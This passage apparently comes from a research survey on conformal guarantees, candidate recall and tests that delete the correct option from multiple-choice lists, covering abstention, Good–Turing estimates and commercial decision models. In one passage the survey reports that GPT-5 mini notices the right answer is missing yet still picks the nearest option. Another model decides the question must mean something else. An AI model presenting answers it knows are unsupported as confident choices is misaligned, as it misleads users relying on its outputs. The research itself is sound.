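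Shahrokhi and colleagues measured when Conformal Language Modeling abstains on problems from the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o-mini solved about 85% of the problems within 25 samples, so a miss rate of 15% was attainable in principle. But the method abstained on everything until the allowed miss rate reached 20%, and it still abstained sometimes until the rate reached 25%. Its filters sometimes discard correct answers, which adds to those that sampling missed.

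Their own method decides whether to answer each question by predicting how many samples it needs. If each sample is correct with probability p, then ln α / ln(1−p) samples, rounded up, include a correct one with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, that is 11 samples. An auxiliary model estimates p from the prompt, a conformal correction compensates for its errors, and the system abstains if the corrected number of samples exceeds its budget. This let the method answer some questions at targets where Conformal Language Modeling answered none.

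### The lowest miss rate that sampling allows

Li and colleagues worked out which targets are attainable at all. They draw K answers to each of n calibration questions, and let $l_i$ be 1 if none of the K answers to question i is acceptable. The minimum achievable risk is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i,$$

which is almost exactly the omission rate in the calibration set. If 400 of 2,000 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, it comes to 19.99%. A target miss rate of 10% is then out of reach for any threshold, because returning all K answers would still miss about a fifth of the time.

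For higher targets, their procedure doesn't need to assume that every list contains a correct answer. The system keeps each sampled answer whose confidence is at least 1 − λ. It counts a miss whenever no acceptable answer is left, whether the threshold removed it or the model never produced it. With m(λ) for the number of misses, it picks the smallest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{m(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

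The added 1 conservatively counts the new question as a miss. The paper's theorem covers every target at or above $\alpha_l$, but this rule requires a target of at least $\alpha_l$ + 1/(n+1). In the example, the minimum target is 20.04% instead of 19.99%. The gap matters only for small calibration sets.

The experiments covered six datasets and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. When the target risk was below the minimum achievable risk, the sets typically missed their target. Otherwise, observed coverage stayed close to the target or exceeded it. Larger sampling budgets lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns. Changing the confidence formula altered the size of the sets but had little effect on whether they met the target, so a better scorer made the sets smaller without making stricter targets attainable.

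The minimum also depends on which answers count as acceptable. Li and colleagues accept an answer if its measured similarity to the reference passes a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff raises the minimum. Lenient grading can therefore make a demanding guarantee look feasible.

### Set coverage stops at candidate recall

Azizi proves the same limit in terms of coverage. A set drawn from the samples can't contain an answer that was never sampled, so set coverage can't exceed candidate recall (which he calls matchability).

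He then measured how far this limit falls below the target in practice, using 2,104 questions from six datasets. Each model reworded every question five times and answered each version ten times, giving 50 answers per question. The table shows set coverage on held-out questions, with a target of 90%.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (synthetic instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
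| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (hard short facts) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

In 16 of the 18 cases, set coverage equalled candidate recall to the last digit shown. The exceptions, both on AmbigInst, were Qwen (100% recall) and Ministral (88% recall). Only two cases met the target.

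Gemma's sets on SimpleQA held 1.66 answers on average, and about four sets in five had no correct answer. A user who took the 90% at face value would see one or two answers and assume that one of them was almost certainly right. The sets were small because the model had produced few distinct answers in 50 tries, although small sets usually indicate a confident and accurate model.

The scoring method could do little about this. In a separate sweep over 30 combinations of model and dataset, 97.7% of the sets built with one setting of the method contained every distinct sampled answer. Azizi designed a more elaborate score that weighs ambiguity in the question separately from gaps in the model's knowledge, but its sets averaged about 2.21 answers, the same as those of a simpler version.

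The recall figures depend on automatic marking, which compares answers by shared words and by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). A Gemini model rechecked 4,118 cases marked as omissions and found a correct answer in 168, which raised recall by up to five points. A second Gemini model agreed with only 73 of those 168. Nobody checked the answers the marking had accepted, so true recall may be lower than the table suggests. With one alternative embedding model, measured recall rose to 100% on all three datasets tested, because that model treated different answers as equivalent.

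### Larger models, more samples and second generators

The three models in the table have 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the two larger Qwen3 models that Azizi added for further tests have 14 and 32 billion. The largest current systems probably have far more. The limit holds at any model size, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often a frontier model omits the answer.

The benefit of a larger model varied by dataset. With 50 answers sampled per question, candidate recall on the same questions was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's recall was higher by 13.5 percentage points on AmbigQA, 10.7 on OpenNQ and 7.0 on TriviaQA, but by only 4.4 on PopQA and 1.6 on SimpleQA, the two datasets with the most omissions. On AmbigInst, its recall was 2.0 points lower.

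Sampling 50 answers per question instead of 5 raised recall by 3.0 to 13.8 points in the 26 cases where recall started below 90%. Most of the gain came early, with each extra answer per rewording adding 2.2 points at the start and 0.3 at the end.

Adding a second generator may help more. In a pilot, Azizi combined the answers of several base models with those of Phi-4, a model from another family. Average recall was 63% for the base models alone, 71% for Phi-4 and 77% for the two together. The combined list also drew on more samples, so the gain isn't due to variety alone. Different generators often fail on the same questions. For each pair of the three models in the table, either both models' samples included a correct answer or neither's did on about four questions in five, compared with about half if their failures were independent.

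It is also hard to know when to consult the second generator. Azizi tested a policy that passed doubtful questions to Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. On PopQA, this added a correct answer for at most 1.3% of the questions on which the system would otherwise have abstained. On SimpleQA, tuning produced a policy that never used the larger model.

### Predicting which questions have a correct sample

If omissions are concentrated in recognisable kinds of question, a system could offer its guarantee only on the others. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include a correct answer. He then calibrated on the questions with a positive prediction. Let ρ be the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Among questions with a positive prediction, set coverage satisfies

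$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; \text{set coverage} \;\le\; 1-\rho.$$

The upper bound is the recall limit applied to the selected questions. The lower bound subtracts ρ because the calibration gives each omission a high score, and a high enough threshold can include that score even though the answer set contains no correct answer. If ρ is above 10%, a 90% target cannot be met on the selected questions.

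The classifier wasn't accurate enough to achieve this. On average across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, a cutoff of 0.5 selected 58% of questions, with ρ at 26.5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 lowered ρ to 16.1% but selected only 19% of questions. Even after rejecting about four-fifths of the questions, a system could cover at most about 84% of the rest.

In the main test of this approach, set coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. The improvement came from selecting easier questions, since selection added no answers to any set. The averages leave out 42 of the 120 evaluations, in which the classifier had only one kind of example to learn from or performed close to chance.

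A simpler classifier did somewhat better on PopQA when it was also given the popularity of each question's subject. Its AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.795, and ρ fell from 29% to 24%. However, PopQA supplies the popularity figures, and a deployed system might not have them.

### Good–Turing estimates and the unseen truth

The classifier uses only the question. Another approach is to check the samples for signs that an answer is missing. In the Bayesian debate about "something else", nobody could calculate its probability. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, now called Good–Turing estimation, that appears to provide an estimate.

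The method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that haven't appeared yet. If $t$ samples include $N_1$ answers that occur exactly once, the estimate is $N_1/t$. With 20 samples and five such answers, it is 25%. The reasoning is to treat one of the 20 samples, chosen at random, as if it came last. It would have been new at that point only if it matched none of the other 19, which is true of five of the 20 samples.

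*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses the missing mass, the total probability of answers not yet sampled, both to decide when to stop sampling and to score unseen answers. Its method estimates that one more sample would reduce the missing mass by about $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that occur exactly twice in $t$ samples, and stops when this reduction becomes small. It also allows a set to include a label called "Everything Else", which represents every answer the model hasn't produced. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The label's score is therefore never below 1, so it enters a set only when the threshold is high, starting with the questions that have the most estimated missing mass.

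They derive these rules by assuming that the model produces each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, because calibration uses real answers, but bad estimates make the label appear more often than necessary. In their tests, the label appeared less often with their method than with competing methods, which they had modified to use the same label. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K with a 95% target, 16% of their sets contained the label, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for a later variant. The gap was much smaller on date questions with a 70% target, where the figures were 25%, 32% and 51% respectively.

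Without that assumption, the chance that the model will produce a new answer can differ greatly from the chance that the correct answer is missing. A model that repeats one wrong answer every time has an estimated missing mass of zero. In a similar case from Azizi's records, Qwen3-8B was asked which European city is home to the Museum of Bags and Purses, and it answered Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times in 50 samples. The correct answer, Amsterdam, never appeared, but the Good–Turing estimate is zero because no answer occurred only once.

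On a question about a film director, 48 of the 50 answers were correct and two wrong names appeared once each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/50, or 4%. By this measure, the list that contains the right answer is more likely to be missing something than the list that omits it.

Over 29 combinations of model and dataset, the Good–Turing estimate detected omissions of the right answer with an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than chance. The share of samples that gave the most common answer did little better, at 0.585. On SimpleQA, Gemma's answers varied less when the right answer was missing, so an overall measure of their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.389 and would have detected omissions better if reversed.

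A detector that Azizi trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.780. It combines 15 features, including several measures of disagreement, the shares of the two most common answers, the length of the question and how often the model refused to answer. He trained it on the other combinations of model and dataset, so it could have seen the same questions answered by a different model. When he also excluded every model from the target's family, the AUROC fell to 0.751. Training on past failures evidently adds information that the counts lack, although the detector still makes many mistakes.

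### Covering the answer or abstaining

A guarantee that holds for every model must allow for abstention. Mouzouni ranks the sampled answers by frequency and adds the symbol ⊥, meaning "none of the sampled candidates", at the end of the list. Each calibration question gets the rank of its first acceptable answer, or the rank of ⊥ if there is none. Conformal calibration then sets a cutoff M, and the system returns the first M entries for each new question.

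With probability at least 1 − α, either the set contains an acceptable answer, or the samples contain no acceptable answer and the set includes the warning ⊥. The proof uses the same ranking argument as for fixed lists, which applies here because every calibration question now has a finite score. The probability of a silent miss, meaning a set with neither an acceptable answer nor a warning, is therefore at most α. This holds even for a model that is always wrong. The scorer doesn't need a "none" option, because a calibrated threshold outside the scorer determines when to include ⊥.

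The warning can be a poor guide to individual questions. Suppose ten samples give B seven times and C three times, so the ranking is B, C, ⊥. With M = 2, the system returns B and C without a warning. If all ten samples give B, the ranking is B, ⊥, and the system returns B with a warning. Whenever M is 2 or more, every unanimous answer gets a warning, even if it is correct. When a unanimous answer is wrong, the samples have omitted the right one, so it is reasonable to warn about unanimous answers, but the warning can't distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones.

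Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee is then weak for individual items. He also reports a simpler figure, the reliability level, which is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. It counts omissions as failures, so it describes unconditional accuracy. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on the multiple-choice test MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Conditional set coverage, which counts only questions that the system could solve, was at least 94.9% in all fifteen main configurations with a 90% target.

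A system can easily satisfy a coverage-or-abstain guarantee by abstaining often. Even a model that is never right meets it 100% of the time if every set includes ⊥, the abstention symbol. Azizi compared four rules for adding ⊥, with 50 samples per question and a target of 90%. The sets of actual answers contained a correct one about 65% of the time.

| Rule for adding the warning | Sets with a warning | Warnings that were right | Covered or correctly warned |
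|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement among answers to the same rewording | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| Calibration step of Noorani and colleagues | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

The samples omitted the correct answer for about a third of the questions, so warnings placed at random would be right about a third of the time. Warnings based on Good–Turing estimates were right only slightly more often. A perfect detector would need to add a warning to roughly a quarter of the sets to reduce misses without a warning to 10%, while the trained detector added one to nearly half. Azizi also ran the calibration step of Noorani and colleagues without their rule for when to stop sampling, and it put a warning on every set in 24 of the 29 combinations.

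The two rules with the least informative warnings do best in the last column. Azizi therefore asks researchers to publish the combined figure together with the coverage from actual answers and the share of sets with a warning.

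## Experiments that remove the right option from a list

Researchers have tested whether a scorer can detect that the right answer is missing without a calibrated warning from outside. They take a multiple-choice question with a known answer, delete the correct option, and leave everything else unchanged. Every remaining option is then wrong, so a model with accurate unconditional confidence would give each one a probability near zero.

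### Three ways to ask

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran the three usual versions of this test on models that answer questions about videos. One version replaces the right option with "none of the above". Another removes the right option, and its instructions allow the model to write "none of the above" if nothing fits. The strictest version removes the right option and requests a letter, with no hint that the answer may be missing.

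A none option makes rejection easy, because the model only has to compare one more option with the rest. It also means that random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a four-option question. Permitting rejection in the instructions, without a none option, removes that help and any effect of the none option's position, but the model is still told that rejection is allowed. The version without a hint tests whether the model rejects the list unprompted. Failure there is hard to interpret, since a model may detect that the right answer is missing and still give a letter because the instructions ask for one.

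The table shows results for five of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of shortened lists that each model rejected.

| Model | None option | Permission | No hint | Accuracy with the answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 52.6 | 1.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 28.0 | 1.0 | 65.6 |
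| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5 | 34.6 | 0.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.0 | 23.2 | 1.6 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 9.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 |

InternVL3 was the most accurate model on the original questions but one of the worst at rejecting a list that lacked the right answer. On a second dataset with four options per question, eight of eleven models chose the none option less than 25% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The position of the none option explains little of this, since Qwen3-VL chose it in 18% to 30% of cases wherever it appeared.

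The odds that a model chose the none option were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had answered correctly before the right option was removed, but most models still picked a wrong option on most of those questions.

Showing the models more frames of each video raised their accuracy but made them less likely to detect that the right option was missing. For one model, going from 8 frames to 16 cut the rejection rate in the permission version from 24.5% to 18.4%. Padding the input with copies of the last frame had almost no effect, which suggests that the extra content mattered more than the extra length. The new frames apparently made it easier to match wrong options to something in the video.

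### Text questions with a none option

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used GPT-4o to select questions where "none of the above" made sense as an option, then replaced either the correct option or a wrong one with that phrase. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the correct one. Accuracy fell much less when the correct option was still listed, so the phrase itself causes little of the drop to 35.0%.

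They summarise the fall in accuracy as 30–50%, although individual models lost between 16 and 60 percentage points. The smallest losses were mostly among models whose accuracy was already low. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%.

Removing the right option reduced accuracy by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a maths problem calculates the answer first and then looks for it in the list, so its absence is obvious. In business ethics, the model has to compare the options, and one always ranks highest. This fits the hypothesis in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) that models choose the least bad option instead of checking whether any option is right.

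*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes existing tests harder by replacing one randomly chosen option in each suitable question with "none of the above". In a four-option question, this removes the right answer a quarter of the time. Average accuracy across 18 models fell by 12.1 points, less than Tam and colleagues found, because *WiCkeD* removes the right answer less often. If the whole loss came from the quarter of questions that lost their right answer, accuracy on those would have fallen by about 48 points, which is close to the losses that Tam and colleagues measured directly.

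The change also altered the models' ranking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on the original tests, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 76.8%. On the altered tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67.0%. An ordinary multiple-choice score can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when a list may be incomplete.

Models seem to favor familiar names even when the none option is correct. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose the none option in only 3.2% of the questions where it was correct and chose a popular name in 67.5% of them.

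Training can make a model more likely to choose "none of the above" when the right answer is missing, but it also makes the model choose it more often when the right answer is listed. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions where the none option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. With the better of two training methods, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the none option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The model had partly learned to choose "none of the above" more often. A none option can also lower accuracy without such training. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding one to lists that contained the right answer lowered one image model's accuracy at identifying birds from 61.4% to 55.7%.

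### Instruction tuning and obedience

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple questions with two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option, and asked them to reply with only A or B. They counted a response as a success if the model said neither was right or gave the true answer. They used one set of instructions with a warning that the answer might be missing, one with no warning, and one that required a choice even if both options were wrong.

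Base models, which have learned only to continue text, did better than versions trained to follow instructions. Without a warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded on 99% of the arithmetic questions, and the instruction-tuned version on 16%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 41% and 0%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, but rose to 100% after further training on preferences. Later training therefore doesn't always lower the success rate, and its effect probably depends on what the training examples reward. The base models may also have succeeded partly because they were less likely to obey the request for a single letter.

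Adding a one-sentence warning raised the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected two wrong sums from 0.1% to 99%. The model could evidently detect that both were wrong and had been giving a letter because of the instructions. The same warning raised GPT-4o's rate only from 0% to 0.9%, although GPT-4o got every question right when one of the two options was correct.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one of the nouns, although comparing the options gave no reason to prefer any of them. Llama 3.1-405B and the base Qwen2-Math-7B refused every time.

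People make the same mistake less often. Fifty volunteers answered 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. On average, they got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and spotted 2.02 of the three trick questions, but 14 volunteers spotted none.

### Confidence after the answer is gone

When A disappears from the earlier example, a none option could take over its probability of 0.55. Wang and colleagues found that the wrong options got most of the probability instead. For six video models, the distributions of the chosen option's softmax probability before and after the right option was deleted largely overlapped. Two Gemma models gave nearly all their choices a probability close to 1 in both cases, and the none option's probability was usually near zero. Tam and colleagues saw a similarly small change on text questions, where GPT-4o mini's average confidence fell by 0.03.

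In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage instead. They took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". An error counts as confident here if the model stated a confidence of 80% or more.

| Model | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors after |
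|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19.2% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 chose the safe option less often than GPT-4o but lowered its confidence more, so it made fewer than half as many confident errors. A confidence threshold would have caught many of GPT-5's mistakes. The figures for a fifth model, Llama 3, are inconsistent because they show more confident errors than total errors.

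The wording of the replacement option makes the rejection rates hard to interpret. Deleting an answer from the list removes no information from the question, so a doctor who knows the deleted answer could fairly say that "insufficient information" is false. This might explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, chose that option so rarely. The confidence figures don't have this problem, because the other three options are still wrong.

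### Newer models on questions they can solve

A model that picks a wrong option may not know the answer. To control for this, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, asked each model every ten-option maths question three times and kept only the questions it got right every time. They then deleted the right answer and let the model write "ABSTAIN". A correct answer scored 4 points, a wrong one scored −1, and abstaining scored 0.

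The study, published in October 2026, includes several newer models. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved. In one condition, the instructions told the model to abstain if no choice was correct, and in the other they gave only the scoring rule.

| Model | Told to abstain if no choice is correct | Scoring rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1% | 31.2% |
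| GPT-5 | 10.2% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.6% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45.5% | 75.7% |

These rates are much lower than those from the older studies, but the test is also easier, because the questions are mathematical and each model has shown that it can solve them. GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 42.2% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, again on questions it had reliably solved and with the explicit instruction. GPT-5 and the Gemini models ran at low reasoning settings and Claude Sonnet 5 at a medium one, and stronger models have appeared since, so the figures probably overstate how often the best current systems fail on such problems.

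The scoring rule gives some reason to guess. A right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%. Kim and Jung varied the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points, which moves the break-even chance from 11% to 33%. With the explicit instruction in place, the error rates changed by less than two percentage points. The models evidently weren't comparing a probability with the penalty, and the wording of the instructions had a much larger effect.

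### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Models usually detect a missing answer more often when they reason before answering, but the size of the increase varies widely. Wang and colleagues asked two video models to check each option against the video. Qwen3-VL's rejection rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2% with a none option, and from 16.2% to 49.9% with permission to reject. InternVL3.5's rate rose from 13.6% to 25.7% and from 6.5% to 18.6% in the same two conditions. Without either hint, Qwen3-VL rejected only 4.4% of lists even when asked to check each option. Its accuracy on the original questions also fell by three points, and its average response to the shortened lists grew from a few words to more than 1,000 tokens.

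The reasoning instructions also told the models to consider whether any option was correct and to choose "none of the above" if none was, so part of the gain may come from a stronger hint.

In Kim and Jung's maths test, GPT-4.1 mini picked a wrong option 58.4% of the time when it had to answer at once and 27.6% when it reasoned first. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 69.5% and 13.6%. Each model reliably solved fewer questions without reasoning, so its two percentages cover different sets of questions and aren't exactly comparable. GPT-5 mini's rate fell only from 13.4% to 12.8%, probably because it reasons internally even when it gives no explanation.

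Elhady and colleagues found that writing out reasoning gave almost no overall benefit. On the tests where they compared answers with and without written reasoning, altering the questions lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points without it and 5.2 points with it. However, the models that answered directly had first seen five worked examples, usually including one where "none of the above" was right, while the models that wrote out their reasoning had seen none. When two small models trained specifically for reasoning wrote out their reasoning, altering the questions lowered their scores by only 2.0 and 2.5 points.

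Tam and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that reasoning alone isn't enough to make models reject a list that omits the right answer. All 28 models reasoned step by step and still averaged 35% when "none of the above" was right. This may be because a model can notice that the right answer is missing and still not reject the list, as GPT-5 mini does in Kim and Jung's transcripts. It correctly worked out that an infinite series sums to about 1.582, found no such option, and chose 1.618 as the closest. On another question it calculated the correct answer of 3, noted that 3 wasn't listed, and decided that the question must have been meant to ask something else.

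### Commercial decision models

TypeSafe AI, Liquid AI and OpenAI now sell models (Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, respectively) whose main output is a set of probabilities over choices the customer supplies. The probabilities always sum to one, even when none of the choices is correct. Munot tested all three models in October 2026 on choosing software tools, finding passages that support an answer, and identifying which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violates.

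He built lists with no correct choice, using either random choices from elsewhere in the dataset or the wrong choices the dataset supplied for the question. He sent lists with and without a none option. Each cell gives the results for Jev, d1 and Luna, in that order.

| Wrong choices on the list | Mean confidence, no none option | Chose the none option when offered |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 95% / 98% / 93% |
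| Random passages | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Tools from the question's own list | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.78 | – |
| Passages from the question's own list | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 84% / 88% / 79% |
| Legal articles | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 37% / 7% / 17% |

In the tests with random tools, the models chose a none option at least 93% of the time when they had one, so they could tell that no tool was suitable. Without that option, they gave an unsuitable tool an average probability of 0.74 to 0.79. A customer who acts on any probability above 0.7 would often run a tool that the same model would have rejected if the list had included a none option.

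Adding a none option helps much less when the wrong choices are plausible. On the legal lists, Liquid d1 chose it only 7% of the time. When the list contained a right answer, in cases with exactly one violated article, d1's expected calibration error was only about 1 percentage point. But its confidence still averaged 0.87 when the list had no right answer. The dataset has 655 cases with one violation and 153 with none, and combining them in those proportions would raise d1's calibration error to at least 15 points.

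The providers' descriptions of the probabilities fit different readings. Munot quotes Liquid AI as promising "calibrated probabilities across a fixed set of outcomes", which suggests conditional confidence. TypeSafe's documentation links a higher probability to a greater chance that the answer is correct, without mentioning that the list must contain a correct answer. OpenAI recommends probability thresholds for routing, filtering and review, which assumes that a score means about the same thing on every list.

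TypeSafe also demonstrates using a threshold of 0.25 to pick out several correct choices from one list. Munot found that the models usually concentrated their probability on one correct choice. On average, the highest and lowest probabilities among the correct choices were 55 to 74 percentage points apart. The best thresholds for recovering all the correct choices and no others were between 0.02 and 0.08, but they worked on only 34% to 64% of lists.

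When he deleted the highest-scoring of several correct choices, the probability of the next one rose sharply. For Jev on the tool lists, it rose from an average of 0.11 to 0.71, although neither that tool nor the query had changed. He also filled lists with five identical copies of one correct choice. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy ranged from 17 to 79 points, and d1 chose the first copy in at least 97% of its answers. The probability therefore depends partly on a choice's position in the list.

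Yes/no scores for separate choices don't have to sum to one. Munot collected them for lists that had several correct choices. The average calibration error was 3 to 9 points, but it rose to 8 to 18 points when the many obviously wrong choices that the models scored below 0.1 were excluded. In eight of nine comparisons, the yes/no scores were also worse than the list probabilities at recovering the exact set of correct choices.

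Small differences in wording changed these scores a lot. For the question about two tennis players, Luna gave every irrelevant passage 0.01 or less when Munot asked whether the passage "supports" the answer. When he asked whether the passage was "needed", one irrelevant passage got 0.80. A customer would therefore have to calibrate the scores separately for each wording.

Luna can also reject a list informally, because it sometimes refuses to answer and returns no probabilities. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, 4% of the other ordinary lists and under 1% of the yes/no questions. Jev and d1 never refused. Munot resubmitted one refused request with single changes, and Luna answered when he added a suitable passage or a none option, or changed the query to match a passage already there. This suggests that Luna refuses many lists because the right answer is missing. But it returns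 no reason for a refusal, so software can't distinguish a missing answer from any other cause. Luna also still answered more than half of the random lists. Its confidence figures in the table cover only the lists it answered.

### Runner-up answers, exam habits and artificial gaps

When a question asks for the best answer, deleting that option makes the runner-up correct. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, where "embryo" is a reasonable choice once "fetus" is removed. They used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, but its labels matched human judgments on only 72.4% of a sample, so some of the 39-point average drop they report probably comes from questions that still had a defensible answer.

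Other studies suggest that this accounts for a small part of the effect. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find "best answer" questions, about 20% of MMLU, and left those questions unaltered. The classifier found 98.9% of such questions in a test, and accuracy still fell sharply on the other MMLU questions. Kim and Jung used two AI systems to flag suspect questions, then checked them by hand. They dropped about 10% of the maths questions and 15% of the general ones, which lowered the error rates on reliably solved questions by only two to five percentage points.

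Exam conventions are a better explanation for some results. A test question normally has an answer, and only 2.5% of MMLU questions include a "none of the above" option. GPT-5 mini chose the number closest to 1.582, which would be sensible for a student who suspected a misprint. In a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, which Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate rose from 0.1% to 99% with a hint, so near-zero detection without one is weak evidence about ability. Exam conventions explain much less when the instructions explicitly tell the model to reject a list with no correct choice. Even if the habit comes from exams, it is still a problem in a deployed system whose generator often omits the answer.

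The hardest objection to answer is that deletion tests may overestimate how well systems that score their own samples can detect a missing answer. The tests remove correct options at random, but a model that samples its own candidates mostly omits answers it doesn't know, and the same model may then have to score the list. Wang and colleagues found that models notice a missing answer less often on questions they can't answer, and Kim and Jung excluded those questions altogether.

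Real failures can also be easier to detect than deletions, because test writers design wrong options to be tempting, while a failed search may return documents on an unrelated subject. Two image models rejected nearly 100% of lists when the wrong options came from unrelated domains, and the decision models behaved similarly with random passages. Detection rates from deletion tests depend heavily on how plausible the wrong options are and do not transfer directly to a particular generator. Tests are closer to real use when they add a "none" option to a model's own samples or supply documents that lack the answer.

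Munot's legal lists are the closest to a natural omission in these studies. They come from cases in which none of the listed articles was violated, so nobody had to delete the right answer. Detection rates in his study were lowest on these lists. However, predicting a court's decision from the facts is difficult, so the models may have failed to identify that there was no violation, rather than identifying this and choosing an article anyway.

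## Measurements of best-of-n sampling and verifier-guided search

In a deletion test, researchers know which lists lack the right answer because they removed it. When a model samples its own candidates, they have to check every candidate against a reference answer. They can then separate omissions from selection errors by comparing candidate recall with the accuracy of the answer that a scorer picks from the same pool.

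Scorers should be compared on the same pool of candidates, because results from different samples may differ only by luck. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), the researchers generate the candidates once, remove the reference answers and correctness labels, run every scorer on the same pool, and restore the labels only after each scorer has chosen. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives every selector the same four samples per problem and hides the vote counts from the verifiers so they can't copy the majority.

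*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) expresses a scorer's gain over majority voting as a share of the largest gain the pool allows:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{scorer}} - A_{\text{vote}}}{\text{candidate recall} - A_{\text{vote}}}$$

If voting gets 50% of questions right, the scorer gets 56% and candidate recall is 80%, then η is 0.2. A scorer that does worse than voting has a negative η. The measure excludes questions whose candidate lists omit the right answer, so a scorer can reach 1 while the system is wrong on most questions.

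*Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes selection errors in which the pool contains a correct candidate but the selector can't use it, for example because the text is a fragment or the answer is in the wrong format. Better parsing might fix these errors, but a better judge wouldn't.

### Repeated sampling since 2024

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* summarises two 2024 studies that shaped this line of work. Brown and colleagues found that candidate recall in maths, code and formal proofs keeps growing with the number of samples, roughly as a power law, while accuracy with majority voting or reward models levels off well below it. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that pass their unit tests limit what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

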